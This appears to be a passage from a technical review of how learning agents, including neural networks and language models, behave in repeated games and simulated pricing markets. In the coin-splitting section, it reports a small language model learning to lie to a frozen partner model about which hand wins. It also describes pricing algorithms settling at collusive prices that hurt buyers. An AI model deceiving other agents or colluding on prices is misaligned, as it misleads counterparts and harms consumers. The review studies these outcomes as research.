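Write θ for one agent's weights and x for the strategy they produce. The matrix D holds the derivatives of x with respect to θ, so a small change Δθ in the weights changes the strategy by about D·Δθ. Let g be the gradient of the agent's payoff with respect to its strategy. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is Dᵀg, where Dᵀ is the transpose of D. A step of size α therefore changes the weights by αDᵀg and the strategy by about

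α · D Dᵀ · g.

The agent's payoff then changes by about α times the squared length of Dᵀg, which cannot be negative, so D Dᵀ is positive semidefinite. If the weights can move the strategy in every direction, D has full rank and D Dᵀ is positive definite. *Exploiting Hidden Structures in Non-Convex Games for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium* (Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2023) derives a more general product, with an extra matrix in the middle, for training methods that rescale the gradient before each step.

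Uniform stability requires purely imaginary eigenvalues for every block-diagonal, positive-definite H. If each agent has its own weights and D has full rank, D Dᵀ is one possible H⁻¹. So and Ma do not analyse neural networks, but their definitions imply that network learners near a uniformly stable equilibrium will, to a first approximation, circle it, whatever the design of the networks. Changes in D during training do not affect this approximation, because they multiply a gradient close to zero. The efficiency theorem concerns only the game's payoffs, so it holds for networks too.

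The convergence theorem is harder to extend to neural networks. Smoothed best-response learners converge because each round retains only a fraction 1 − η of the previous departure, and a plain gradient step does not damp departures this way.

### A softmax policy with two actions

Suppose a network outputs one number z, the logit, and the agent plays its first action with probability x = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The derivative of x with respect to z is x(1 − x), a special case of the softmax formula in *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (2018). If training adjusts z directly, D Dᵀ is (x(1 − x))². One factor of x(1 − x) shrinks the step in the logit, and the other reduces how much that step changes the probability.

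(x(1 − x))² falls from 1/16 at x = 0.5 to about 0.0001 at x = 0.99, so learning nearly stops once play is almost deterministic. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this a loss of plasticity.

A natural gradient step avoids the slowdown by rescaling the gradient to cancel the softmax's derivative, as *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) explains. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoff for defecting is always 1 higher than for cooperating, a natural gradient step of size 0.1 raises the logit for defection by 0.1 every round. The table compares the two methods at this step size.

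| Probability of defecting rises | Plain gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| from 50% to 99% | about 1,080 rounds | 46 rounds |
| from 99% to 99.9% | about 9,050 rounds | 23 rounds |

Garrido-Merchán pairs softmax policy gradient with multiplicative weights, also known as exponential weights. The two match exactly, but only if the policy gradient is the natural gradient.

Agents that learn with plain gradients can appear to have settled when they are far from an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who starts by cooperating 99 percent of the time still cooperates 98.9 percent after 100 rounds. A flat training curve is therefore weak evidence that agents have reached an equilibrium.

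In matching pennies, two plain-gradient players with a step size of 0.1 who start near the even mix spiral outwards because nothing damps their movement. Their distance from the even mix doubles about every 2,200 rounds. Adding an entropy bonus to each player's payoff restores the damping. If the bonus is 0.1 times the entropy of the player's strategy, the distance shrinks by about 0.2 percent a round.

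Near a smoothed equilibrium, natural gradient learners with an entropy bonus match logit learners exactly, in that a step size of α gives the same eigenvalues as a learning rate of η = αβ. *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization* (2024) proves that with enough entropy regularisation, these learners approach a logit equilibrium at a geometric rate. That equilibrium can still be bad, as it is for the stag hunters at β = 1.

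### When the weights cannot reach every strategy

If D loses rank, D Dᵀg can be zero even though g is not. Training then stops at a point that is not an equilibrium. Suppose a seller chooses between a low, a middle and a high price, and its network has a single weight θ that sets the three logits to −θ, 0 and θ. If the middle price earns 1 and the others earn nothing, the seller does best at θ = 0, where it charges the middle price a third of the time. Gradient training stops there, although always charging the middle price would earn three times as much.

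In a one-shot game, giving each action its own adjustable bias is enough to keep D from losing rank, because the network can then shift probability between any two actions. But D still comes close to losing rank when play is almost deterministic. A network that has to act in many different situations may also have too few weights to choose well in all of them.

Sakos and colleagues prove convergence for hidden monotone games. A game is monotone if, when the players move from one joint strategy to another, the gradients of their losses change on balance in the direction of the move. It is hidden if the players control their strategies only indirectly, through parameters such as a network's weights. Their method multiplies each player's gradient by a matrix that corrects for how the parameters map to strategies, so the strategies move as if the players adjusted them directly.

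If the hidden game is strongly monotone, the squared distance to equilibrium falls like 1/t when players estimate their gradients from samples, and geometrically when they know the gradients exactly. If the hidden game is only monotone, the guarantee covers only the players' average strategy over time. All these results require the singular values of D to stay within fixed positive bounds.

Sakos and colleagues also tested the method on a version of the El Farol bar game, in which 30 players each decide whether to go to a bar that may be crowded. Each player adjusted five numbers, which a fixed network turned into a probability of going. Across 100 random starts, ordinary gradient descent failed to reach the equilibrium, while the rescaled method approached it exponentially fast.

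Reaching a Nash equilibrium can hurt the agents while benefiting others. The earlier two-firm Cournot example is a strongly monotone game. If the firms' networks met the rank condition and chose output without reference to past play, this method would lead them to the Nash output. The firms would earn less there than at joint monopoly, but buyers would be better off.

The rank condition may fail during training even if it holds at the start. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) proves that, with high probability, it continues to hold in certain two-player zero-sum games. Each player is a network with one hidden layer and random initial weights, and the players take turns updating. The proof shows that the weights move only a short distance in total, so they stay in the region where the condition holds.

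The required width grows with the cube of the number of training examples, so doubling the examples requires a network eight times as wide. Practical networks usually have many layers of limited width, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem also does not help separate efficient from inefficient equilibria, because every outcome of a zero-sum game is weakly Pareto optimal.

### Shared weights

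If two agents use the same weights, a training step based on one agent's payoff also moves the other agent's strategy. With D₁ and D₂ for the derivatives of the two strategies, and g₁ and g₂ for the two payoff gradients, agent 1's strategy changes by about

α · (D₁D₁ᵀg₁ + D₁D₂ᵀg₂).

The second term depends on agent 2's payoff, so the agents are no longer independent learners. The matrix that multiplies their gradients is also no longer block-diagonal, which violates an assumption of uniform stability.

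If one network sets the same probability of heads for both players in matching pennies, the two players' gradients are always equal and opposite, so the weights never move. This is true even at 90 percent heads, where the column player loses 0.64 on average but could win 0.8 by always showing tails.

Shared weights can also make agents cooperate. Suppose one network sets the probability p of cooperating for both players in the prisoner's dilemma. If the trainer credits each player's action with that player's own payoff, both gradients lower p. But because both players use the same p, each player's average payoff is 1 + p. If the trainer instead calculates how this payoff changes with p, training leads to full cooperation. The same calculation for the four sellers in Lee's market would lead them to the joint-monopoly price.

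A vendor links its clients' updates when it keeps training a single network on all their profits. Two shops that start with copies of the same pretrained network still update separately if each trains its own copy on its own profits.

### Momentum and anticipation

Many training methods use momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the next one. The next strategy then depends on the last two strategies, so the eigenvalue formula for smoothed learners doesn't apply. In matching pennies, logit learners with β = 0.1 converge at learning rates below about 0.02 without momentum, but only below about 0.0001 when each step includes nine tenths of the previous one. At a learning rate of 0.001, the players' distance from the even mix shrinks by 0.1 percent a round without momentum and grows by 2.6 percent a round with it.

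Some of Toonsi and Shamma's learners forecast their payoffs by extending the recent trend, and respond to that forecast. This can stabilize mixed equilibria that simpler learners would leave, including inefficient ones.

One of Toonsi and Shamma's examples is a coordination game with three actions per player. The players get 1.33 and 2.17 on average at its fully mixed equilibrium, and 2 and 4 at one of its strict equilibria. Standard anticipatory learners still converge to the mixed equilibrium if they start close enough to it. Learners with memory can therefore settle at mixed equilibria where both players would gain by changing strategies together, even counting only strategic payoffs. This does not contradict So and Ma's theorem, because the mixed equilibrium in this game is not uniformly stable.

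In another example, both players get 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. Toonsi and Shamma construct learners that converge to playing each of the two actions half the time, which gives each player only 0.5 on average. But they prove that in games like this, the learning rules they study can converge to such a mix only if their internal variables are unstable.

Anticipation does not prevent lock-in either. Toonsi and Shamma sketch a proof that strict equilibria attract a family of gradient learners with stable internal variables, at least when each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from two-player games.

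### Noisy payoffs and estimated futures

So and Ma's convergence theorem assumes that players see one another's exact mixed strategies, but a network in training usually receives only the payoff of the action it took. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) shows that the size of each logit update depends on the probability of the chosen action and on how concentrated the policy is. If an agent plays one of two actions 99 percent of the time, the rare action changes the logits 99 times as much as the common one for the same estimated advantage, so the agent learns mostly through occasional large updates.

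Natural-gradient methods are noisier still. Morrill, Saleh and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, explain that an unbiased payoff estimate has to correct for how often the agent tries each action. This correction cancels out in the plain softmax update but remains in neural replicator dynamics, where it raises the variance. So although neural replicator dynamics keeps nearly deterministic policies learning, it also magnifies the noise from rare actions.

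Noise can prevent learners from settling on mixed equilibria. In *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025) add random shocks to follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of learning rules that does not discount older payoffs. They prove that, at any noise level, every player's strategy comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time, and that play can converge only to pure Nash equilibria. In zero-sum games where learners without noise would circle a mixed equilibrium, noisy learners drift away from it on average.

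An entropy bonus counteracts this drift, but the learners' strategies still fluctuate. In matching pennies with β = 0.1, for example, two natural-gradient learners might estimate their gradients from their own sampled payoffs. By a linear approximation, each learner's probability of heads would then typically be about 11 percentage points away from one half at a step size of 0.01, and about 3.5 points away at 0.001.

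Agents that care about the future also have to estimate continuation values, the payoffs they expect after the current round. Errors in these estimates can break a more basic assumption, that each update raises the agent's own payoff if the other agents keep their strategies fixed. Suppose a player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma wrongly believes that cooperating will bring a later benefit of more than 1. Training then makes the player more likely to cooperate, even though defecting gives a higher payoff. Multiplying a gradient by a positive-definite matrix cannot reverse its direction, so the stability condition does not cover this learner.

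Some convergence guarantees still hold when agents learn from sampled returns in games whose state changes over time. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, prove that policy gradient converges with high probability to an equilibrium that meets a second-order condition if it starts close enough. It can reach deterministic equilibria in a finite number of steps, but not with a softmax policy, which never gives any action a probability of exactly one. The second-order condition ensures that an equilibrium is stable, not that it is efficient, so agents can still get locked into an inefficient one.

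### Policies that respond to past play

If an agent's network takes past actions as input, the agents are playing a repeated game, even if the payoffs in each round stay the same. An action in one round affects what others do in later rounds. A player can therefore influence part of the payoff that its own action could not change in the one-shot game, so strategic Pareto optimality in the one-shot game no longer describes what the agents can gain.

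Payoffs also stop being linear in a player's own probabilities. Suppose a rival in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates until the agent first defects, and then defects forever. The agent cooperates with the same probability p in every round and gives each round 80 percent of the weight of the one before. Its total payoff is 10 if it always cooperates, 7 if it always defects and 5.8 if p is 50 percent. A gradient learner that starts with p below about 54 percent therefore ends up always defecting, even though always cooperating would give it a higher total payoff.

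When the learners are neural networks, the diagonal blocks of the game Jacobian are no longer zero, so its eigenvalues need not sum to zero. The efficiency proof by So and Ma does not apply, because it relies on payoffs that are linear in each player's own strategy.

*On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) showed that gradient learners can even settle at points that are not equilibria. For example, suppose one player chooses a number x and gets ½x² − 2xy, while the other chooses y and gets 2xy − y². Gradient learners that start near zero and take small steps converge to x = y = 0. The first player would gain there by moving in either direction, but the second player's adjustments keep drawing both back.

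*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) studies players who jointly steer a system whose state depends on their past actions. Each player's action is a linear function of the state, and each player's costs are quadratic. The researchers sampled 1,000 two-player games at each of many parameter settings. In 0 to 25 percent of the games, depending on the setting, policy gradient would almost surely avoid the Nash equilibrium the researchers had found, even with exact gradients and very small steps.

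At one such equilibrium, the eigenvalues are 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06. A positive value means that departures from the equilibrium shrink. The values do not sum to zero, and the two negative ones are enough to drive the learners away. In two of these games, players who started close to the equilibrium ended up cycling, and their average payoffs did not necessarily match those at equilibrium. Each policy had only two adjustable numbers, so the failure to converge did not depend on the complexity of neural networks.

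## Experiments with neural-network agents in small games

In small games, researchers can work out the efficient outcome and check whether trained networks reach it. In these experiments, agents that receive the same reward often settle on a safe equilibrium even when a better one exists. Agents in repeated prisoner's dilemmas often end up defecting, even though they could sustain cooperation by responding to each other's past actions.

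### Missing the better equilibrium

In the climbing game, both agents always receive the same payoff:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The agents do best if they both play A. But early in training the partner acts almost at random, and against a random partner the row player averages −6.3 from A and 3.7 from C. Both agents therefore drift towards C. The column player can then get 6 instead of 5 by switching to B, and once it does, the row player gets 7 by following. They stay at B because switching to A alone would lower the payoff to −30. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this pattern as an example of relative overgeneralisation, in which agents prefer an action because it does well on average against arbitrary partner actions.

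In *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022) trained a separate network for each agent and ran each method with five random seeds. They tested two standard methods, MAPPO and MAA2C, which train a policy alongside a critic, a second network that estimates future payoffs. Neither method reached the payoff of 11 with two agents or with three.

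Giving the critic better information does not solve the problem. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares agents that each have their own critic with agents whose critic takes both agents' actions as input. The two designs give the same policy gradient on average. In 50 runs of each, the agents converged to the third action, which has a payoff of 5 in the table above.

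Christianos and colleagues also tested agents on all 21 distinct two-by-two games in which both agents rank the same outcome first. Fifteen of these have only one equilibrium, so only six test whether agents choose well between equilibria. MAA2C and independent Q-learning did not consistently solve three of the six, and all three resemble the stag hunt.

In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021), agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, played a stag hunt in which each agent gets 4 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter receives a penalty. Over ten random seeds, the agents rarely learned to hunt stag together, and did so even less often when the penalty was larger. With a penalty of 10, hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner does so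 more than 11 times in 12.

The failure also occurs when agents have to move around to hunt. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) places two agents, a stag and two plants on an eight-by-eight grid. None of the independently trained pairs learned to hunt the stag together. In a foraging task that Christianos and colleagues used, two agents receive a reward of 1 for collecting food together and lose 0.6 for a failed attempt. Agents trained with the standard methods earned about zero or less.

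However, average payoffs against a random partner do not always predict the result. In the penalty game, each agent gets 10 if one plays A and the other plays C, −100 if both play A or both play C, 2 if both play B, and 0 otherwise. Against a random partner, A and C each average −30 and B averages 0.67, yet MAPPO and MAA2C both reached the payoff of 10 in Christianos and colleagues' runs. A 2021 benchmark they cite found that many algorithms fail in this game too, so the result seems to depend on the training settings.

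### A stag hunt with a risk parameter

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, varied how agents treat risk in a stag hunt on a nine-by-nine grid. The agents each collect a stag or a hare, then meet to receive payoffs, and repeat this as often as they can in 75 steps. Each agent gets 4 if both bring stags and 2 if both bring hares. If they bring different animals, the one with the hare gets 2 and the other gets nothing.

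A parameter τ sets the agents' attitude to risk. Agents with τ at 0.05 or below settled on hunting hare and earned about 20 per episode between them, while those with τ at 0.5 or above settled on hunting stag and earned about 60. Risk-neutral agents also came to hunt stag. Gonzales and colleagues' formula makes agents with a larger τ more risk-averse, but in their experiments they treat agents with a smaller τ as more risk-averse, and the results fit the interpretation used in the experiments.

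The choice of animal explains only part of the gap, because a joint stag hunt gives only twice the reward of a joint hare hunt. If nearly every meeting in an episode was of one kind, the stag hunters also met more often, about 7.5 times per episode compared with 5 for the hare hunters.

Gonzales and colleagues then made one agent take a fixed action at random moments. The stag hunters lost a much larger share of their return than the hare hunters, whose payoff does not depend on which animal their partner hunts. But the two groups' returns started at different levels, and a pair earning 60 would have to lose two thirds of its return to fall to 20.

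The experiment uses a single training seed and provides little evidence about independent networks. Its agents estimate payoffs with a linear formula instead of a neural network, and a solver computes their strategies together from both agents' estimated payoffs.

### Mutual defection

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, so each agent gets 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Each network sees the whole history of play and could learn to reward cooperation. But agents trained only against each other ended up defecting under two learning methods, each run with ten seeds. An agent whose partner always defects loses 1 whenever it cooperates and gains nothing, so it never discovers that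 cooperation might raise its payoff.

In theory, perfectly rational players would also defect in every round of a game with a known last round, but Weis and colleagues argue that 100 rounds are enough for small networks to behave as if the game had no end.

Language models start out more cooperative, but training can remove this tendency. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, so that each player maximised its own reward. They used three games:

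- In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the actions had neutral labels so that the models would not recognise the game.
- In an item-splitting game, each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both players know the values. Players claim items at the same time and receive them in proportion to their claims.
- In a coin-splitting game, each player privately learns a hand of rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages before making their claims.

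The models converged to greedy play in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's payoff started above the greedy level and then fell to it. In the coin game, the agents truthfully told each other their hands and then each claimed all the coins.

Both players in these runs used the same set of weights, so the agents were not separate learners. But as in the earlier example of a shared network, crediting each action with the reward of the player who took it still leads to defection.

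Ordinary training also teaches a model to exploit a partner that does not learn. As Garrido-Merchán notes, treating the other agent as part of the environment is valid when that agent is frozen. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. In the coin game, the smaller model learned to take a growing share, sometimes by lying about which hand wins. This happened in three runs, and a single run against GPT-5 nano had the same result.

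A language model's earlier training can also affect how much it cooperates. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models cooperate less in public goods games, where each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pot. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that agents that first practise on games where defection is the equilibrium can keep defecting in games where cooperation would work.

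### Optimism about the partner

Agents can miss a good equilibrium because they average over a partner's early mistakes. One remedy is hysteretic Q-learning, which gives less weight to bad results by using a smaller learning rate when a payoff is worse than expected. If that rate is a tenth of the usual one and the partner in the climbing game plays at random, the agent's estimate for A settles around 6.7 and its estimates for B and C settle at 5.4 or below. Both agents therefore start moving towards A.

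An agent that learns this way is still independent, because it uses only its own payoffs. It can also adapt to a partner that learns differently. If the partner settles on C, playing A keeps yielding 0, and the agent eventually stops choosing it. This is consistent with Mohammadi and colleagues' result for risk-seeking agents.

However, optimistic learners also overvalue gambles that depend only on chance. With the same learning rates, an action that yields 14 or −14 with equal probability would be valued at about 11.5, more than an action that always yields 11. Lenient learning, a related method, also gives less weight to bad results, and one version for neural networks reduces this leniency as training goes on.

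Pareto actor-critic, Christianos and colleagues' own method, assumes that the partner will always choose whatever is best for the agent. In a stag hunt where an agent gets 4 for hunting stag with its partner and 3 for hunting hare while its partner hunts stag, the agent therefore hunts stag, whatever its partner has been doing. The method reached a reward of 11 in both climbing games and 10 in the penalty game, and it reached the best equilibrium in all 21 two-by-two games.

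Each Pareto actor-critic agent updates using only its own payoffs, so the method meets the definition of independent learning, but the critic also needs the other agents' actions and observations during training. Rival firms would not normally share these observations. The method also assumes that all agents prefer the same outcome, so it would not produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. If its partner has settled on hare, a Pareto actor-critic agent will keep hunting stag alone.

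The computation needed to find the best joint action also grows exponentially with the number of agents. Christianos and colleagues tested an approximation that needs less computation, but it did not reach the best payoff of 11 in the three-agent climbing game. In the foraging task, the full method did badly when its critic used one-step returns, because the critic overestimated future payoffs.

Changing one agent may be enough. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) proposes training one member of a pair to value its partner's payoff as well as its own. In the stag hunt from earlier sections, an agent that maximises the sum of both payoffs should hunt stag if its partner does so more than 3/8 of the time, compared with 3/4 for a selfish agent. Such an agent needs to know its partner's payoffs, so it is not independent.

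In the 2018 grid experiment, newcomers whose partners already hunted stag often learned to hunt with them when they trained with a moderate amount of recorded data on the partners' behaviour.

### Accounting for the partner's learning

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains by cooperating only if this makes its partner more cooperative later. LOLA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, builds this into training. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' weights and J₁ is the first agent's expected payoff, an ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise J₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead adjusts θ₁ to raise

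J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change it expects from the partner's next training steps. Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the agent takes into account how its own behaviour will change what the partner learns. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's last action. But LOLA needs the partner's weights and payoffs, so it is not independent learning, and Piche and colleagues consider it too expensive for language models.

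In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explain why such methods lead to cooperation. They use the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as Weis and colleagues. Against a partner that learns in the ordinary way, the best strategy is extortion. For example, an agent might repay cooperation only 80 percent of the time and always repay defection with defection. A partner that always cooperates then gets 0.6 per round, while the extorting agent gets 1.2. The partner would get about zero by always defecting, so it learns to cooperate.

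When two such agents play each other, neither gains from extortion. If both start by cooperating and reciprocate cooperation 80 percent of the time, cooperation soon dies out and each scores an average total of about 5 over 100 rounds. If one switches to reciprocating every time, its total rises to 8. Each therefore has a reason to become more cooperative, and if both always reciprocate, each gets 100.

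Meulemans and colleagues found that agents need both ordinary and learning-aware partners to reach cooperation. Across 32 seeds, mixed groups cooperated, but groups of only learning-aware agents stayed at mutual defection. Over 64 seeds, LOLA agents cooperated when they anticipated a few of their partner's training steps, but when they anticipated many, they tried to extort each other and both earned little.

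The COALA-PG method treats a series of games, including the partner's training between them, as one long game. It counts as independent learning because it needs only the agent's own payoffs and observations. Agents trained with it cooperate with each other and extort ordinary learners. But an agent has to observe its partners learning many times, which is easy to arrange in a simulation but not in a market.

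An earlier method, M-FOS, had produced cooperation in simple strategy tables with exactly calculated payoffs. When Meulemans and colleagues used it to train neural networks on sampled games, the whole group defected. They attribute this to the method weighting the current game too heavily compared with later ones. COALA-PG also outperformed the older methods in a two-player game about harvesting apples and cleaning a river, where its agents earned more and shared the cleaning more fairly. These network experiments used five seeds each.

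Advantage alignment is a cheaper approach that Piche and colleagues adapted to language models. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent expected. Ordinary training reinforces an action at time t in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage alignment adds

β · γ · A₂(t) · Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) · A₁(k),

where A₂ is the partner's advantage, γ discounts the future, and β here sets the strength of the new term instead of the randomness of a reply. If recent play has gone well for the agent, the term reinforces actions that help the partner. If it has gone badly, the term reinforces actions that hurt the partner. The agent thus learns to reciprocate.

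The table shows average payoffs for the Qwen model, over three seeds, with the added term and without it. The efficient payoffs are approximate.

| Game | Without the term | With the term | Efficient payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 1.0 | 2.96 | 3 |
| Item splitting | 83 | 111 | 128 |
| Coin splitting | 29 | 41 | 50 |

The trained agents also hold up fairly well against greedy partners. In the coin game, they earned 26 while the greedy agent earned 30. Agents trained to maximise the players' total reward earned only 17.5 while the greedy agent earned 51. Piche and colleagues also used ordinary methods to train new agents against frozen advantage-alignment agents, and the new agents learned to cooperate, on average over eight seeds. The method can therefore work with partners trained differently, at least when they start from the same base model.

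Training is not independent, because it uses the partner's advantages, which are calculated from the partner's rewards. Rival firms would have to share profit data to train agents this way, though after training each agent needs only its own observations.

The method is also unreliable. Two of eight seeds ended in greedy play, and all three runs with another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down into malformed output. In the item game, the gain disappeared when agents trained only against their own latest version, without earlier ones.

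### Training against varied partners

Weis and colleagues trained agents without giving them any information about their partner's payoffs or learning rule. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies chosen at random, without being told which it was facing. The agents learned to cooperate with one another under both learning methods tested, with ten seeds for each.

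Because its partners vary, an agent has to work out whom it is playing and adapt within a single game. This adaptation makes it vulnerable to extortion by other learners, and mutual extortion then turns into cooperation, as Meulemans and colleagues describe. When Weis and colleagues told agents at the start who their partner was, the agents did not need to adapt in this way and went back to mutual defection.

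This is still independent learning, although the designer chooses the training partners. A vendor could train a pricing agent against many simulated rivals without contact with real ones. If the agent learned to reciprocate, it might answer a rival's price cut with one of its own, which could discourage such cuts and keep prices high at buyers' expense.

The agents mostly defect against fixed strategies that do not reciprocate. A new agent trained against a frozen adaptive one learned to exploit it, earning about 1.25 per round with A2C, a standard actor-critic method. Results with A2C were also less stable. When two A2C agents that had learned extortion trained against each other, they first moved towards cooperation, but some of the five runs later fell back to mutual defection. Weis and colleagues tuned the A2C settings separately for each experiment and reported the best ones, so an untuned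 pair might do worse.

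## Simulated markets with conventional learning algorithms

When sellers in a market fail to cooperate, buyers pay less, whereas in the small games of the previous section a failure to cooperate only hurt the agents themselves. Researchers have run pricing algorithms against each other in simulated markets since at least 2008, mostly using simple methods without neural networks. The resulting prices have ranged from cost to nearly the monopoly level, and researchers disagree about why.

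### Q-learning sellers

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment that started much of the current debate. Two Q-learning sellers competed in the two-firm version of Lee's logit market, where the Nash price is 1.47 and the joint-monopoly price is 1.93. Each seller could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the joint-monopoly price.

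A Q-learning seller keeps a table of long-run profit estimates. The entry Q(s, a) is its estimate for charging price a in state s. Here the state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 225 states and 3,375 entries. After charging a in state s, earning profit π and arriving in state s′, the seller updates a single entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)].

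The step size α is the weight on new information, the maximum is taken over the prices a′ available in the next period, and δ = 0.95 is the weight on future profit. The seller usually charges the price with the highest entry, but sometimes it explores by picking a price at random. In the version that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the chance of exploring starts at 100 percent and falls to 67 percent after 100,000 periods and 2 percent after a million.

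They measured success by the profit gain, which is 0 percent at the Nash price and 100 percent at joint monopoly. They tried 10,000 combinations of step size and exploration schedule, with 1,000 runs each, and the average gain was between 70 and 90 percent for every combination. The gain reaches 85 percent when both sellers charge about 1.77, only two thirds of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price, because profit changes little near the monopoly price. At 1.77, the two sellers together earn 0.19 more than at the Nash price, and buyers lose 0.26.

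Calvano and colleagues also ran sellers that, in theory, could not gain from cooperating. With δ = 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16 percent, and the coarse price grid alone could account for a gain of up to 12 percent. Sellers without memory of past prices did only slightly better than that. The researchers concluded that the high prices came from learned responses to rivals' past prices, and they also tested this by forcing price cuts. In about half of the runs in their main version, each seller's final strategy was a best response to the other's along the path they followed.

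At the midpoint of the parameter grid, sellers needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, although prices began to rise much earlier. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2024) cites a report that the price of the average product on Amazon changed every ten minutes in 2018. At that pace, 850,000 periods would take 16 years.

### Exploration settings or algorithm design?

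A Q-learning seller updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged, so its estimates for other prices may be badly out of date. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that, in a market where the cheapest seller makes every sale, whether Q-learners charged high prices depended on whether they updated their estimates for one price at a time or for all prices together.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains how outdated estimates can lead to cooperation. In its prisoner's dilemma, two players each have $2, which they can keep or invest in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With g = 1.8, each player ends up with $3.60 if both invest and $2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor ends up with $1.80 and the other with $3.80.

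The players use Q-learning without memory of past play, so they cannot punish each other. While both invest, each player's estimate of the payoff from investing reflects a partner who also invests. Now and then a player tries keeping its money, does better, and switches. The partner soon switches too, and both players' estimates for keeping their money fall quickly because they now do so in most rounds. They rarely try investing, so their estimates for investing still date from when both invested. Investing therefore looks better again, and both return to it.

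Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. In a continuous-time approximation with players that start from identical estimates, they prove that it can persist only if the probability of exploring is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

The threshold is 67 percent for g = 1.8 and 18 percent for g = 1.2. If g = 1.8 and players explore 10 percent of the time, the formula for the cooperative state implies that they prefer investing about 99 percent of the time. The coupling disappears if the algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the same process can sustain the high prices that Asker and colleagues found.

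The threshold may also explain why Calvano and colleagues' memoryless sellers priced almost competitively. Those sellers explored heavily at first. Heavy exploration would lead Banchio and Mantegazza's players to the competitive state, which remains a resting point when exploration falls.

Other researchers have questioned how easily Q-learners reach high prices. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner report that Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov found no collusion among Q-learning sellers that explored enough, and that den Boer and colleagues saw no immediate reason to expect Q-learners to collude easily. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that sellers trained to collude in one environment stopped colluding when moved to another.

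But firms choose how much their algorithms explore, and they may not choose enough to bring prices down. Conjeaud (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, studies a game in which two owners each pick an exploration setting for their Q-learner. In every equilibrium, both owners earn more than in the one-shot Nash equilibrium. In simulations, the owners still choose more exploration than would be best for them jointly. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that firms using Q-learning have a positive probability of staying at supracompetitive prices forever. The paper's lower bound on this probability rises as exploration falls.

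The practical importance of these results depends on how many firms use Q-learning to set prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that there is little evidence that this practice is widespread.

### Seven learners in every pairing

In October 2026, Bichler and colleagues published a round robin of seven other learning algorithms as a baseline for language-model agents. Two sellers offer identical goods that cost them 0.10 per unit. Buyers want 1,000 units and will pay up to 0.36 each. The seller with the lower price makes all the sales, or the two split them if their prices are equal. Each seller chooses from 21 prices, spaced 0.013 apart.

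If both sellers charge k steps above cost, each earns k/2 steps per unit of total demand. A seller that undercuts by one step earns k − 1, which is more whenever k is above 2. The symmetric equilibrium prices are therefore 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126, which Bichler and colleagues call the competitive region.

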